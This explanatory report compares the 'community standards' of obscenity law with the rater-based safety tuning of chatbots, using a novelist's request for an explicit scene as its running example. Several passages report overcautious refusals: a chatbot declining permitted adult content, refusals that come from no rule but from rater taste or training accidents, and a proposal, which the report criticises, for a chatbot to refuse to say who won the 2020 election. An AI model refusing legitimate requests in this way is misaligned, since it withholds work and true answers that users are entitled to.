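# Whose standards decide what counts as unsafe AI output

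## Community standards in obscenity law, on platforms and in AI training

A novelist asks a chatbot to write a sexually explicit scene between two adult characters. The chatbot may write the scene, leave out the explicit parts, or decline. Who decided how it should respond?

The standards for unsafe output come partly from the company that makes the chatbot, whose staff write rules about what it should produce. They also come from people whom AI companies pay or invite to compare or label outputs. Researchers call these people annotators, labellers or crowdworkers, and this report calls them all *raters*. The companies then train their models on the raters' choices. *Preference-based safety tuning* means using such choices to teach a model to avoid outputs that raters, or a model standing in for them, judge worse or harmful. One trained model then serves everybody, so the raters' sense of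 what is too explicit or too dangerous affects all its users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how ChatGPT and the company's other models should behave, puts the users of such systems in the hundreds of millions.

Since 1957, American courts have judged obscenity by a *community standard*, the level of tolerance that a decision-maker attributes to a group and uses to judge whether something is acceptable. Social media companies later adopted the phrase for their own rules. Both courts and platforms found it hard to say who made up the community and what those people would tolerate. A company that trains a chatbot has to decide both, even if it doesn't notice that it is doing so.

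OpenAI's answer to the novelist has changed. Its first published rules, from 2024, barred content unfit for "a professional setting". Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quoted the rules' examples, which were erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the 2025 rules reclassified erotica and gore as sensitive content that the model may produce in appropriate contexts. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults, and Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* reported plans for an "adult mode" in early 2026. OpenAI delayed the launch several times. The Brazilian newspaper Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that by September 2026 the launch had no date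 and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

### How raters' choices shape an answer

A chatbot begins as a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of human writing to predict which words come next. Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the model at this stage tends to reproduce whatever was in its training text, including harmful and biased speech. The main technique for changing this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which in its simplest form has four steps.

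1. **Raters compare outputs.** The company shows a rater several answers to the same request and asks for a ranking by some criterion, such as which answer is less harmful. For the novelist's request, one answer might contain the explicit scene and another might stop at the bedroom door.
2. **The company combines the judgements.** Where several raters saw the same answers, an *aggregation rule*, such as majority vote, turns their choices into one. If two raters out of three pick the tamer scene, the tamer scene wins.
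3. **The company trains a reward model.** This is a second model, which learns from the combined choices to give any output a score. It can score scenes that no rater ever read.
4. **The company trains the chatbot against the reward model.** The chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training process adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If tamer scenes score higher, the novelist gets a tamer scene.

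The third step gives a small number of people wide reach. Raters might compare a few hundred sexual scenes, and the reward model extends the pattern in their choices to every such scene users later request. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the raters' choices, but the raters matter just as much.

In another variant, a language model rather than a person makes the comparisons, using written principles that people have chosen. Coyne reports that early studies found this method much cheaper than human feedback and about as good or better on benchmarks.

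The four steps don't specify whose tolerance the raters should express, and two research teams handled this in opposite ways in 2022. OpenAI's researchers, describing an early model called InstructGPT, wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences"; they drafted the raters' instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mostly let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". With the same technique, the standard was the researchers' at OpenAI and largely the crowdworkers' at Anthropic. Both descriptions are four years old and are poor evidence of how either company trains its models now.

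### From the most susceptible reader to the average person

Obscenity law began with a test that Lord Chief Justice Alexander Cockburn set in *Regina v. Hicklin* in 1868. Material was obscene if it tended to "deprave and corrupt" people who were open to such influences and might come across a copy. The case concerned *The Confessional Unmasked*, a pamphlet alleging depraved practices in the Roman Catholic Church, which Henry Scott, a fervent English Protestant, published in the 1860s. Magistrates seized 252 copies and ordered them destroyed, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. A court recorder named Hicklin revoked the order, and Cockburn reinstated it.

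Some American courts adopted the *Hicklin* test and applied it to isolated passages. A book written for adults could therefore be found obscene because of what one page might do to an unusually impressionable reader. English law has kept part of the test. Ormerod and Laird (2021), in *Obscene publications*, point out that the English statute substantially reproduces Cockburn's words, though it focuses on the people likely to encounter the material in the circumstances.

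The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the *Hicklin* test in *Roth v. United States* (1957) because it might cover material that dealt with sex legitimately. A jury had convicted Samuel Roth, a New York bookseller, of mailing an obscene book and obscene circulars. The Court upheld the conviction and held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech does not protect obscenity. But it also narrowed the definition of obscenity. Courts now had to ask whether, "to the average person, applying contemporary community standards", the dominant theme of the whole work appealed to "prurient interest", which the Court explained as a tendency to excite lustful thoughts.

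*Roth* thus made the average reader the standard instead of the most susceptible one, and required the work to be judged as a whole rather than by isolated passages. The decision left vague how anyone was to find out what the average person thought. The trial judge had told Roth's jurors that they were the "exclusive judges of what the common conscience of the community is", and that they should consider young and old, educated and uneducated, religious and irreligious. Beyond that, the jurors had to rely on their own experience.

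If a chatbot company refuses all adults' requests for explicit scenes because it cannot tell which of its users are children, it sets its standard by the most susceptible user, much as an English court would have done in 1868. That precaution may be defensible, and it is one reason age checks matter so much to the novelist. A Crítica reports that OpenAI made its adult mode conditional on having a way to verify age and keep minors out.

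### The Miller test

For sixteen years after *Roth*, the justices could not agree on what the decision meant. Albert's history of the doctrine, *Imagine a Community* (2023), cites a count of thirteen Supreme Court obscenity cases between 1957 and 1968 that produced fifty-four separate opinions. The justices began watching the disputed films together in the Court's basement. From 1967, the Court reversed a conviction without an opinion whenever at least five justices, each applying their own test, found the material protected. It disposed of thirty-one cases this way.

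A majority finally settled on a definition in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973). The facts were mundane. Marvin Miller ran a mass mailing to advertise illustrated sex books, and five of his brochures reached a restaurant in Newport Beach, California, where the manager opened the envelope with his mother beside him. They complained to the police, and a jury convicted Miller under state law. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the California court to reconsider under a new test, with three parts. A work is obscene only if it meets all of them:

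- An average person who applied "contemporary community standards" would find that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest.
- It depicts or describes sexual conduct "in a patently offensive way", and state law specifically defines that conduct.
- Taken as a whole, it lacks "serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value".

Prurient appeal and patent offensiveness depend on the community. The test's wording on patent offensiveness does not mention a community, but the Court treated both as "essentially questions of fact" and allowed a jury to measure them by the standard of its own area rather than a national one. However, the First Amendment protects a work with serious value, in the Court's words, "regardless of whether the government or a majority of the people approve" of its ideas. A book with serious value therefore cannot be banned even if the community finds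 it prurient and patently offensive.

The standard referred to the average person so that jurors would not judge material by its effect on a "particularly susceptible or sensitive person" or on a totally insensitive one. To show what Californians would tolerate, the prosecution had called a police officer who specialised in obscenity offences. He had conducted a statewide survey and had testified as an expert twenty-six times in the year before the trial. The Court found no error in allowing his testimony.

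*Miller* was decided 5–4. The dissenters included William Brennan, who had written *Roth* but had since concluded that no formula could separate obscenity from protected speech. William Douglas, also dissenting, wrote that the Court had worked hard to define obscenity and failed. The majority replied that the law does not demand perfect precision and that different juries may reach different results about the same material. Teaching American History's *Miller v. California* notes that *Miller* remains the controlling precedent.

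The novelist would have little to fear from this test. Albert writes that courts and commentators generally agree that the First Amendment protects most pornography, and the third part of the test also protects an explicit scene in a serious novel. A chatbot that declines to write the scene applies a far stricter standard than American criminal law.

Part of the reason is what raters see. A rater who compares two outputs for harm makes a judgement close to the first two parts of *Miller*, but does not consider the third, which concerns the work's value, unless the company asks about that too, for instance in a separate comparison for helpfulness. The rater also cannot judge the work as a whole, because there is only a scene, with no novel around it. The finished chatbot also lacks context. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a company account of how it writes its rules,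 acknowledges that the assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current conversation and rarely knows the user's full situation. In this respect chatbot safety has moved back towards *Hicklin*, which allowed a work to be judged by isolated passages.

### "Community standards" on social media

*Content moderation* means setting and enforcing rules about what users may post on a platform. Facebook moderated content from early on but had no public rules for its first five years. It published some in 2009 and called them "community standards". Albert reads the name as a reference to American obscenity law, but acknowledges that Facebook may not have intended one.

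A company team wrote Facebook's Community Standards and applied them in every country where Facebook operated, although the name suggested that users had set the rules. Judd Hoffman, an American lawyer, was one of the drafters. Albert argues that in both obscenity law and content moderation, the word "community" disguised a way of making decisions that was neither predictable nor accountable. This criticism fits platforms better than courts, because jurors come from a particular place and courts publish their reasons. Albert draws a similar contrast when describing what private rules lack.

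Payment companies went further than Facebook and dropped any reference to a community. Websites that sell explicit material depend on card networks, which decide what they will process. One Mastercard rule forbids the sale of images that are "patently offensive" and lack serious artistic value. Those phrases plainly come from *Miller*, but the rule doesn't mention local law or community standards, and no jury applies it. Albert suggests calling the result a multinational standard, in the corporate sense. OpenAI's 2024 rule similarly relied on the norms of an imagined office without giving any actual office a say.

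Chatbots also differ from platforms in that when a chatbot refuses a novelist's request, the novelist has no text to point to. A platform moderator rules on something a user has already written, and the user knows what the platform took down.

### Where the comparison with obscenity law is weak

Obscenity is a crime, so a prosecutor has to persuade a jury, the defendant is presumed innocent, and an appeals court can review the constitutional question for itself. A chatbot's refusal is a private product decision. The First Amendment restrains governments, so it gives a novelist whose request is refused no claim against OpenAI. By OpenAI's own account, anyone at the company can propose changes to the Model Spec, and staff from a range of departments approve the final text. The company publishes the rules and collects public feedback, but it makes the decision itself. Unlike a jury, it also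 has its own position to protect, and one goal of the Model Spec is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate".

The stakes for any one person are also lower. Nobody goes to prison over a refused scene, and the novelist can write it unaided, so it would be odd to require all the procedures of a criminal trial. But a verdict covers one defendant and particular material, and the Court accepted that the next jury might disagree. A reward model helps set the answer for every user in advance, and if its raters were unusually prudish, there is no equivalent of a second jury to correct them.

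The refusal may also have been nobody's decision. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented the February 2025 version as covering every reason for which the company intends its models to refuse. Yet OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not fully follow the document, because training lags behind the rules and sometimes teaches behaviour that conflicts with them. Jurors, by contrast, intend their verdict even when it is wrong. The novelist cannot tell from the reply whether the refusal came from a rule, the taste of some raters, or an accident of training.

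"Unsafe" also covers more subject matter than obscenity, which *Miller* confined to depictions and descriptions of sexual conduct. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which described the 2024 version, listed rules on information hazards and people's privacy as well as content unsuitable for work. According to Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, when OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, it tightened restrictions on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and dangerous activities as well as explicit sexual content.

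The average person is a poor judge of several of these. Whether a set of instructions would help someone build a bomb is mostly a question of fact, and the tolerance of people in Maine or Las Vegas has little bearing on it. Self-harm content endangers readers who are already vulnerable, so a standard built around the average reader could miss the people who most need protection. *Roth* rightly rejected *Hicklin*'s focus on susceptible readers for books about sex, but that focus is more defensible here. Slurs are also difficult because the people they target may be a small part of any average. The legal comparison is strongest for material whose main fault is that it offends, such as profanity, gore and the novelist's scene.

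## Deciding which questions raters should settle, and in what role

Before recruiting raters, a company has to decide which questions about safety it wants them to answer. Some have answers that don't depend on anybody's opinion. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine, the answer is dangerous however many raters approve of it. But whether a joke is offensive is a matter of how some group reacts to it. On other questions, reasonable people still disagree even when they know all the facts and what everyone else thinks. The novelist's request raises questions of the last two kinds. A survey could measure how many adults would be offended by the scene, but it couldn't show whether a chatbot should write such scenes for the adults who want them.

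This way of sorting the questions comes from Coyne, who describes three roles that raters can play in answering them. American and Canadian courts had already done some similar sorting for obscenity, and eventually took several decisions away from the community.

### Limits that courts put on the community

A year after *Miller*, the justices faced an indefensible verdict from a jury that had applied community standards. The manager of a cinema in Albany, Georgia, had shown *Carnal Knowledge*, a film about two college friends preoccupied with their sex lives. Many critics had listed it among the ten best films of 1971. Police seized the film in January 1972. A jury watched it and convicted the manager, who received a $750 fine and twelve months' probation.

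In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), Georgia argued that patent offensiveness was a question of fact that the jury had answered, so the conviction should stand. All nine justices voted to reverse. Writing for the majority, William Rehnquist denied that juries have "unbridled discretion" over what is patently offensive. *Miller* had given examples of what a state could punish, such as depictions of "ultimate sexual acts" and lewd exhibition of the genitals, and the Court treated those examples as marking a limit. Rehnquist wrote that a conviction for depicting a woman with a bare midriff could not stand even if a properly instructed jury were unanimous. The justices watched the film, *Carnal Knowledge*, and found nothing close to the examples. The camera did not focus on the actors' bodies during the sex scenes, and nudity alone was not enough to make the film obscene.

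William Brennan agreed with the result but complained that the Court would have to keep deciding such cases one by one. A company that limits what its raters may condemn takes on the same task, because someone has to read a sample of the scenes that raters marked as harmful and overturn any verdict against something as mild as a bare midriff.

Thirteen years later, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Pope v. Illinois* (1987) that juries may not use community standards to decide whether a work has serious value. Detectives in Rockford, Illinois, had bought magazines from two attendants at adult bookstores. The trial judges told both juries to judge the magazines, including their value, by how ordinary adults across Illinois would view them. The majority found this instruction unconstitutional because a work's value does not vary with local acceptance. It said jurors should instead ask whether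 a reasonable person would find serious value in the work, even if only a minority of the population would agree. Illinois objected that jurors would be at a loss without a community standard. Byron White, writing for the Court, answered that juries in injury suits had applied a "reasonable man" standard for generations.

The Court sent the attendants' case back to Illinois, where their convictions could stand if the appeals court concluded that no rational juror could find value in the magazines.

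Antonin Scalia joined the opinion but doubted it would change much. He found it implausible that a jury would convict under a statewide standard and acquit under a reasonable-person one. He also thought it impossible to assess literary or artistic value objectively, because accomplished people have found art in the replication of a soup can. Harry Blackmun read the ruling to mean that a majority may not dictate to art critics, literary scholars or scientists what value they find in a work, so a minority view among reasonable people may be enough to protect it.

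Scalia was probably right that replacing one imaginary person with another changes few verdicts. Blackmun's reading matters more in practice because it affects how a company should count raters' votes. If three raters out of ten see literary merit in the novelist's scene, that may be enough on Blackmun's reading, even though a majority vote would record that the scene has none.

### From tolerance to harm in Canada

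Canada's highest court went further and eventually dropped the community from its test. *Obscenity* (Robertson, 1992), a research paper for the Canadian Parliament, describes the case of Donald Butler, who faced 250 counts for running a Winnipeg shop that sold and rented hard-core videotapes. The statute covered material whose dominant characteristic was the "undue exploitation of sex", and Canadian courts decided what was undue mainly by what the community would tolerate. The Supreme Court kept that standard in *R. v. Butler and McCord* (1992). It treated the whole nation as the community and asked what Canadians would not tolerate other Canadians seeing, regardless of what they would choose to see themselves.

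But the Court already measured tolerance by harm. Justice Sopinka reasoned, in Robertson's summary, that the more strongly material seemed to predispose people to anti-social acts, such as mistreating women, the less the community would tolerate it. Explicit sex combined with violence would almost always be undue. Degrading or dehumanising sex would be undue if the risk of harm was substantial. Other explicit sex was generally acceptable unless its production involved children. Material that would otherwise be undue could be acceptable if it had a serious artistic purpose. Sopinka conceded that it might be impossible to prove a direct link between obscenity and harm, but held that Parliament could act on a "reasoned apprehension of harm". The Court upheld the law and ordered a new trial.

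The final break came in 2005, in *R. v. Labaye*. Jean-Paul Labaye ran l'Orage, a members' club in Montreal where people met for group sex. A trial judge convicted him of keeping a "common bawdy-house", an offence that covered premises for indecent acts. The Quebec appeal judges who upheld the conviction found that Canadian society does not tolerate such practices, according to a case summary by the Supreme Court of Canada. The Supreme Court's *Judgments in Appeals* (2005) records that the Court set aside the conviction, with two of its nine judges dissenting.

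Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin first asked who the "community" is in a society whose members disagree, and how anyone can know what it would tolerate if it has never heard of the conduct. Jochelson and Gacek, in *Reconstitutions of Harm*, quote her conclusion that the old test had served as "a proxy for the personal views of expert witnesses, judges and jurors". Under the new test, prosecutors had to show a recognised kind of harm: to people who encounter the conduct against their will, to those who take part, or to society by predisposing others to anti-social behaviour. The harm also had to be serious enough to be incompatible with the proper functioning of society. The club l'Orage screened its members, everyone consented, and the sex took place behind a code-locked door.

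A chatbot that writes an explicit scene for an adult who asked for it resembles l'Orage more than a cinema. Nobody comes across the text unwillingly, at least until the novel is published, and no real person takes part in the scene.

The change did not stop judges from relying on their own taste. Jochelson and Gacek examined 48 later cases that relied on *Labaye* and found that judges still filled gaps in the evidence with inference, sometimes by treating the harm as obvious. AI companies also ask raters about harm, but a rater who sees two scenes on a screen has even less evidence about their consequences than those judges had, and will probably fall back on taste too.

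### Three roles for a rater

Suppose a rater marks the tamer of two scenes as less harmful and the company's researchers disagree. According to Coyne, whether the researchers should defer to the rater depends on what they hired the rater to do.

Designers may want raters to extend the designers' own judgement. They know roughly what they want but cannot read every output, so they hire people to answer as they would. If they think a rater has misjudged a scene, they have no reason not to overrule that rater.

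A rater may instead supply *evidence*, which gives the designers a reason to change their minds. The rater needs relevant knowledge to give evidence of a fact, such as whether a dose is safe. To give evidence of what a population thinks, the rater must either be good at detecting other people's views or belong to a representative sample. *Miller*'s jurors did something similar for their own area.

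When raters have *authority*, their decision gives the designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, even if the designers are still convinced it is mistaken. Coyne thinks no single rater has this standing, but a group might if the company selects it to represent the population and consents to its authority. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" for high-impact decisions. Its discretion could still have limits, as the Georgia jury's did.

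The table below gives the practical consequences that Coyne draws from each role.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which output fits company policy better? | Compare with the designers' own labels, or measure agreement among raters | Usually a single yes or no |
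| Evidence of facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true, or harmful? | Measure agreement among raters | Usually a single yes or no |
| Evidence of a population's views | A representative sample, or people who judge others' views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Use neither the designers' labels nor agreement | Record the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Use neither the designers' labels nor agreement | Needs a moral argument; majority rule is a starting point |

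How a company combines raters' judgments matters most when the raters disagree. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters call a scene offensive. If the company hired them to apply its policy, the other 40 have probably misread the policy, and the company loses little by recording the scene as offensive. If it hired them to show what the population thinks, the disagreement is part of what it wanted to measure, and it should record that 60 per cent found the scene offensive.

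The role also determines whether it matters that raters are unrepresentative. A company that only wants to extend its own judgement needs raters who resemble its designers, so it doesn't matter if they don't represent the population. A company that wants to know a population's views needs each group in proportion. Coyne argues that a company that wants to find out what is actually harmful needs variety more than proportion, because people in a particular situation may foresee harms that outsiders overlook. That is a good reason to ask the targets of a slur about it, even when they are a tiny part of the population.

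Raters can serve as both evidence and authority, as juries do. Following the philosopher David Estlund, Coyne points out that people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court selects them at random. Designers can also adopt an outside standard as their own by deciding that they want whatever the community wants. But extension and authority are incompatible. If designers pick raters who agree with them, coach them with worked examples and overrule them when they disagree, the raters lack the independence that authority requires.

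When a language model makes the comparisons, the people who write its principles are using it to extend their own judgement. The model also provides a kind of evidence, drawn from its training text, about what words such as "harmful" mean and when they apply. That evidence may reflect community standards, independent moral thinking, or a mixture of the two.

### When a company confuses the roles

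Coyne describes three failures that result from mixing up the roles, and one project can suffer from all of them.

*Self-defeat* occurs when parts of the process work against each other. A company might ask raters to express their community's standards and then dismiss those who disagree with its designers. Coyne finds a milder case in Anthropic's 2022 research, where researchers relied on raters' own judgement but also ran a chat channel to discuss hard cases, through which the researchers' views could influence the raters. Coyne accepts that the channel may have been necessary to keep the work going.

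*Fragmentation* comes from instructions that don't tell raters which role they have. OpenAI's 2022 instructions told them to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Given the novelist's scene, one rater might guess at OpenAI's policy, another might consider what the neighbours would think, and a third might go by personal taste. The reward model then learns from mixed answers to different questions. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why raters so often disagree, which is plausible but untested.

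*Misattribution* means telling the public that raters have one role while giving them another. A company might announce that a representative panel sets its limits on sexual content while its staff quietly overrule the panel, which would also make the company look less responsible for those limits than it is. The name of Facebook's Community Standards was similarly misleading.

The argument rests on how researchers described their methods in published papers, and Coyne leaves open how many faults in finished chatbots come from confused roles. The loss of minority views is probably one such fault. A company may intend to reflect a whole population but still remove raters whose answers stand out, or treat those answers as noise and average them away, because these steps make sense when raters only extend the designers' judgement.

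### Matching the role to the question

Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role mainly by what would settle the question. Whether a medicine's dosage is right is a matter of fact, and a chatbot's designers have no special knowledge of medicine, so raters should supply evidence of the facts. Whether it is offensive to repeat crude words from popular music depends on how a group reacts, so raters should supply evidence of what the population thinks. When neither facts nor shared attitudes settle the question, the choice is between extension and authority. Coyne chooses extension for the chatbot's tone of voice, because the company owns the product and has a reputation to protect, and authority for political controversies, which a representative group should decide.

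Coyne's example of a political controversy is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that the question has a factual answer but argues that refusing to give it raises questions of democratic legitimacy. This is the least convincing of the recommendations, because a representative panel's vote for refusal would give the company a binding reason to withhold a true answer. In *Pope*, the Court stopped communities from deciding a work's value because value doesn't depend on local approval. The same reasoning applies to who won an election.

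The novelist's scene raises two kinds of question. Raters can supply evidence of how offensive people find it, but whether a chatbot should write it anyway is a contested question. Coyne points out that responsibility is clear if the company decides, and that letting a representative group decide would stop a handful of designers from choosing for everybody. Coyne does not say which consideration should prevail for sexual content.

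Because one request can call for several kinds of rater, Coyne's main recommendation is that companies split harmlessness into separate dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions and method of combining ratings. This takes more computing power, but Coyne cites experiments in which rating each aspect of an answer separately worked better than using one overall rating.

It also leaves open how much each dimension should count. Coyne replies that any single score already contains an implicit weighting, and that a company can decide the weights by asking again which role fits. That is true, but it only replaces the question of what the weights should be with the question of who should set them. The *Miller* test avoids weighting because serious value alone is enough to keep a work from being judged obscene. A company could use a similar rule for physical danger and let a chemist's judgement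 of a bomb recipe override any number of raters who saw nothing wrong.

### Authority for people the company pays

Coyne argues that raters could have authority over a company even though it chooses them, pays them and writes their questions, because people who hold authority can delegate it to a body that then has authority over them. Governments create independent agencies to supervise the government itself, and a company could likewise set up a panel and let it work independently.

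The main obstacle to raters' independence is the company's power to disregard their decisions, not the fact that it pays them. The state pays jurors too, but they are independent because no American court can overturn a jury's acquittal, although an appeals court can set aside a conviction, as in *Jenkins*. A company that dislikes its raters' decision can reword the question and ask again, or discard the data, without anyone outside finding out. Coyne acknowledges that companies seldom explicitly agree to be bound. Raters are only advisers until the company makes such an agreement in a form it cannot quietly withdraw.

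Designers can also keep control by choosing who decides. The "jury learning" system that Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022 models every rater in a dataset and lets the person running it choose which groups determine the result, and in what proportions. Coyne classes it under authority because it makes the choice of whose view should count explicit. But if designers choose the make-up of the jury, its verdict isn't independent of them.

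Another objection is that raters who say which output is more harmful are reporting a belief, which at most gives the designers evidence. Coyne replies that many of these questions are so open-ended, and the cases so hard, that answering them amounts to making a decision. This is hard to reconcile with Coyne's account of fragmentation, in which open-ended instructions are a defect. Raters can hardly exercise authority together if they don't know they are deciding anything and each understand the question differently. Coyne's reply works better for a question that makes the decision explicit, such as whether the system should be able to produce the output at all.

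### What agreement among raters proves

Researchers often check raters' work by measuring how much they agree. One common measure, Cohen's kappa, takes the share of cases on which two raters agree and corrects it for chance agreement. If two raters agree on 80 per cent of cases and would be expected to agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

A high kappa suggests that raters are applying the same standard, but that standard may be wrong. The jurors Rehnquist imagined, who unanimously found a depiction of a bare midriff obscene, would have agreed perfectly while applying the wrong standard.

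Condorcet's jury theorem gives a mathematical reason to trust a majority on questions of fact. If three raters each have a 70 per cent chance of being right about a dose, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 78 per cent of the time, and the figure rises as more raters join. But if each rater has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority of three is right about 35 per cent of the time, and extra raters make it worse. Laypeople judging an unfamiliar drug could easily be in that position. Raters who learned the same mistake from the same instructions are not independent, so their agreement adds little evidence.

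Coyne regards agreement as the wrong check when raters represent a population, because populations disagree and the company wants to know by how much. But low agreement can mean either that raters differ about the scene or that they answered different questions about it, and kappa cannot distinguish the two. A company therefore has to make its question clear before it can treat disagreement as information about the public.

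### How vague "harmless" can be

"Harmless" is the word most likely to split raters in this way. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that defining it was not their goal. Coyne argues that instructions to avoid harm usually have too little detail to convey the designers' preferences, and that "harmlessness" refers to several different qualities. If so, the word has little definite meaning in training until someone writes instructions, and without them each rater privately decides what it means.

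Courts have heard the same complaint about their own terms. Brennan, dissenting in *Pope*, objected that a term as vague as "obscenity" gives sellers no fair notice. In *Butler*, the defence argued that the word "undue" was too vague to apply. According to Robertson, Sopinka answered that law cannot avoid terms that escape precise definition, and that earlier judgments had given this one an intelligible meaning. In the United States, *Miller*'s list of examples helped clarify what counted as obscenity. Without it, the justices in *Jenkins* would have had little to check the Georgia verdict against. A vague word can therefore be workable if examples and past decisions narrow it, but raters who receive only the word have neither.

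There is also a case for leaving "offensive" undefined. In a passage that Coyne quotes, Anthropic's researchers recommended human feedback for intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize". A reader can often tell that a sex scene is gratuitous without being able to say why, and a long definition might not capture that intuition. But this only supports leaving the word undefined, and an instruction can do that while still making clear whose view the rater should give.

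A company could show raters two drafts of the novelist's scene and ask which better fits its policy on erotica. It could instead ask whether most adults in the raters' country would find the explicit draft offensive, or whether the chatbot should be able to write it. Coyne cites survey research in which tiny changes in wording substantially altered people's answers, and calls for experiments on how instructions affect raters. Without such experiments, a company cannot assume that it would end up with the same chatbot whichever question it asked.

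## Choosing the community: local, national or worldwide

A company that asks raters whether most adults in their country would find a scene offensive assumes that the country is the right community. It could just as well ask about a city, everyone who speaks a language, or everyone who uses its product. The choice of community can determine how the novelist's request is answered before any rater sees it.

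Suppose a chatbot serves two imaginary countries and refuses whatever a majority objects to. Country A has 60 million adults, and 30 per cent of them object to explicit scenes. Country B has 40 million, and 90 per cent object. 80 per cent of the chatbot's users live in A, and users in each country object at the same rate as adults there generally.

| Community | Share who object | What the novelist gets |
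|---|---|---|
| Each country separately | 30 per cent in A, 90 per cent in B | The scene in A, a refusal in B |
| Both countries together | 54 per cent | A refusal in both |
| The product's users | 42 per cent | The scene in both |
| The stricter country | 90 per cent | A refusal in both |

Each person's opinion is the same in every row. American courts argued for half a century over whether to apply local or national standards in obscenity cases, and they had only one country to consider.

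### Local juries and material that travels

*Roth* did not specify which community's standards applied. According to Albert, some lower courts asked what the whole country would accept and others asked about a smaller area, while some commentators thought "contemporary community standards" referred to a period rather than a place. William Brennan argued for a national standard in 1964, but only one other justice joined his opinion.

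In *Miller v. California*, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that the Constitution required a national standard for obscenity. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the country was "simply too big and too diverse" for a single formulation, and that making states prove a national standard would be futile. The people of Maine or Mississippi did not have to accept what Las Vegas or New York tolerated. The same reasoning should keep Maine's standards from being applied in Las Vegas, and it does if the material is a film in a local cinema. It is harder to apply to printed matter sent by post, because one seller can reach every town in the country.

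The U.S. Supreme Court faced that problem a year later in *Hamling v. United States* (1974). The defendants had published an illustrated edition of an official report on obscenity and mailed a brochure with explicit photographs to advertise it. A jury convicted them over the brochure but could not agree about the book. The trial took place before *Miller*, and the judge had told the jury to apply national standards. The Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four, explaining that *Miller* had not required jurors to apply the standards of any precise geographic area. Jurors could draw on what they knew of the people around them.

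The defendants had also asked for a delay so that the court could draw a new jury with more young people, because officials had last filled the jury pool almost four years earlier. The Court saw no error in the refusal. Even when everyone agrees on which community to use, the standard depends on which of its residents are counted.

Brennan, who had by then given up on defining obscenity, dissented. He warned that national distributors would have to cope with the standards of "every hamlet" their goods might reach. Because they could not find out what each place would tolerate and would fear the cost of defending themselves somewhere remote, they would resort to "debilitating self-censorship". The majority accepted that distributors would face different standards in different districts but did not consider this unconstitutional.

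In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Court made the speaker responsible for adapting to local standards. Sable ran a dial-a-porn service, which played recorded sexual messages to callers across the country, and argued that local standards could not fairly apply to a national telephone line. The Court answered that Sable could decide how to comply, for example by hiring operators to find out where calls came from or arranging for the telephone company to block some areas. Albert points out that these methods might have been convoluted or even impossible, and that this did not trouble the majority.

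### The justices divide over the internet

Website owners in the 1990s could not hire operators to screen their audience by location, as telephone services could. When the US Supreme Court struck down an internet indecency law in 1997, it observed that under community standards, any message available nationwide would be judged by the standards of the community most likely to be offended. A parent who emailed birth-control information to their 17-year-old at college could have broken the law if people in the college town found it indecent.

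Congress tried again with a narrower law, which made it a crime for commercial websites to let children see material "harmful to minors". The definition followed *Miller*, including its community standards. Booksellers, a gay newspaper, a sexual-health site and others sued. An appeals court blocked the law because publishers would have to put an age check on anything the "most puritan" community might condemn.

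In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2002), eight justices voted to set that ruling aside, but they agreed on little else. Their only common holding was that relying on community standards did not by itself make the law too broad. The opinions disagreed about who should bear the burden when one publication reaches many places:

- **Clarence Thomas** put it on the publisher. Anyone who sends material into a community must respect its standards, and a publisher who dislikes this can use a medium that allows it to choose its audience.
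- **Sandra Day O'Connor** wanted a national standard for the internet. She doubted that the country was too diverse for one, because the California-wide standard in *Miller* had already covered both Berkeley and Bakersfield.
- **Stephen Breyer** read "community" in this law as the nation's adults, mainly because a congressional committee had said so.
- **Anthony Kennedy** objected that a publisher who wants to reach only broad-minded neighbours cannot keep out an "eavesdropper" from a conservative town, who then decides what everyone may see. He added that a national standard would vary anyway, because local jurors would apply it.
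- **John Paul Stevens**, the only dissenter, argued that community standards had originally shielded speakers from the least tolerant people. Online, a community that wanted to live without certain material could remove it for everybody.

Thomas made the best factual point, which was that the challengers had not produced one exhibit whose legality would depend on which American community judged it. Kennedy answered that nobody could measure the variation without first asking "community standards as to what?" Two towns might agree about hard-core photographs and disagree about sex education. O'Connor likewise suspected that Americans would differ more over material for adults than over material for minors. The same caution applies to AI companies, because a finding that two countries agree about bomb recipes does not show that they agree about erotica.

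Courts later struck down the law, as the Digital Media Law Project's *"I Know It When I See It." The View from Where?* records. That left lower courts to choose between local and national standards.

### Kilbride and Little

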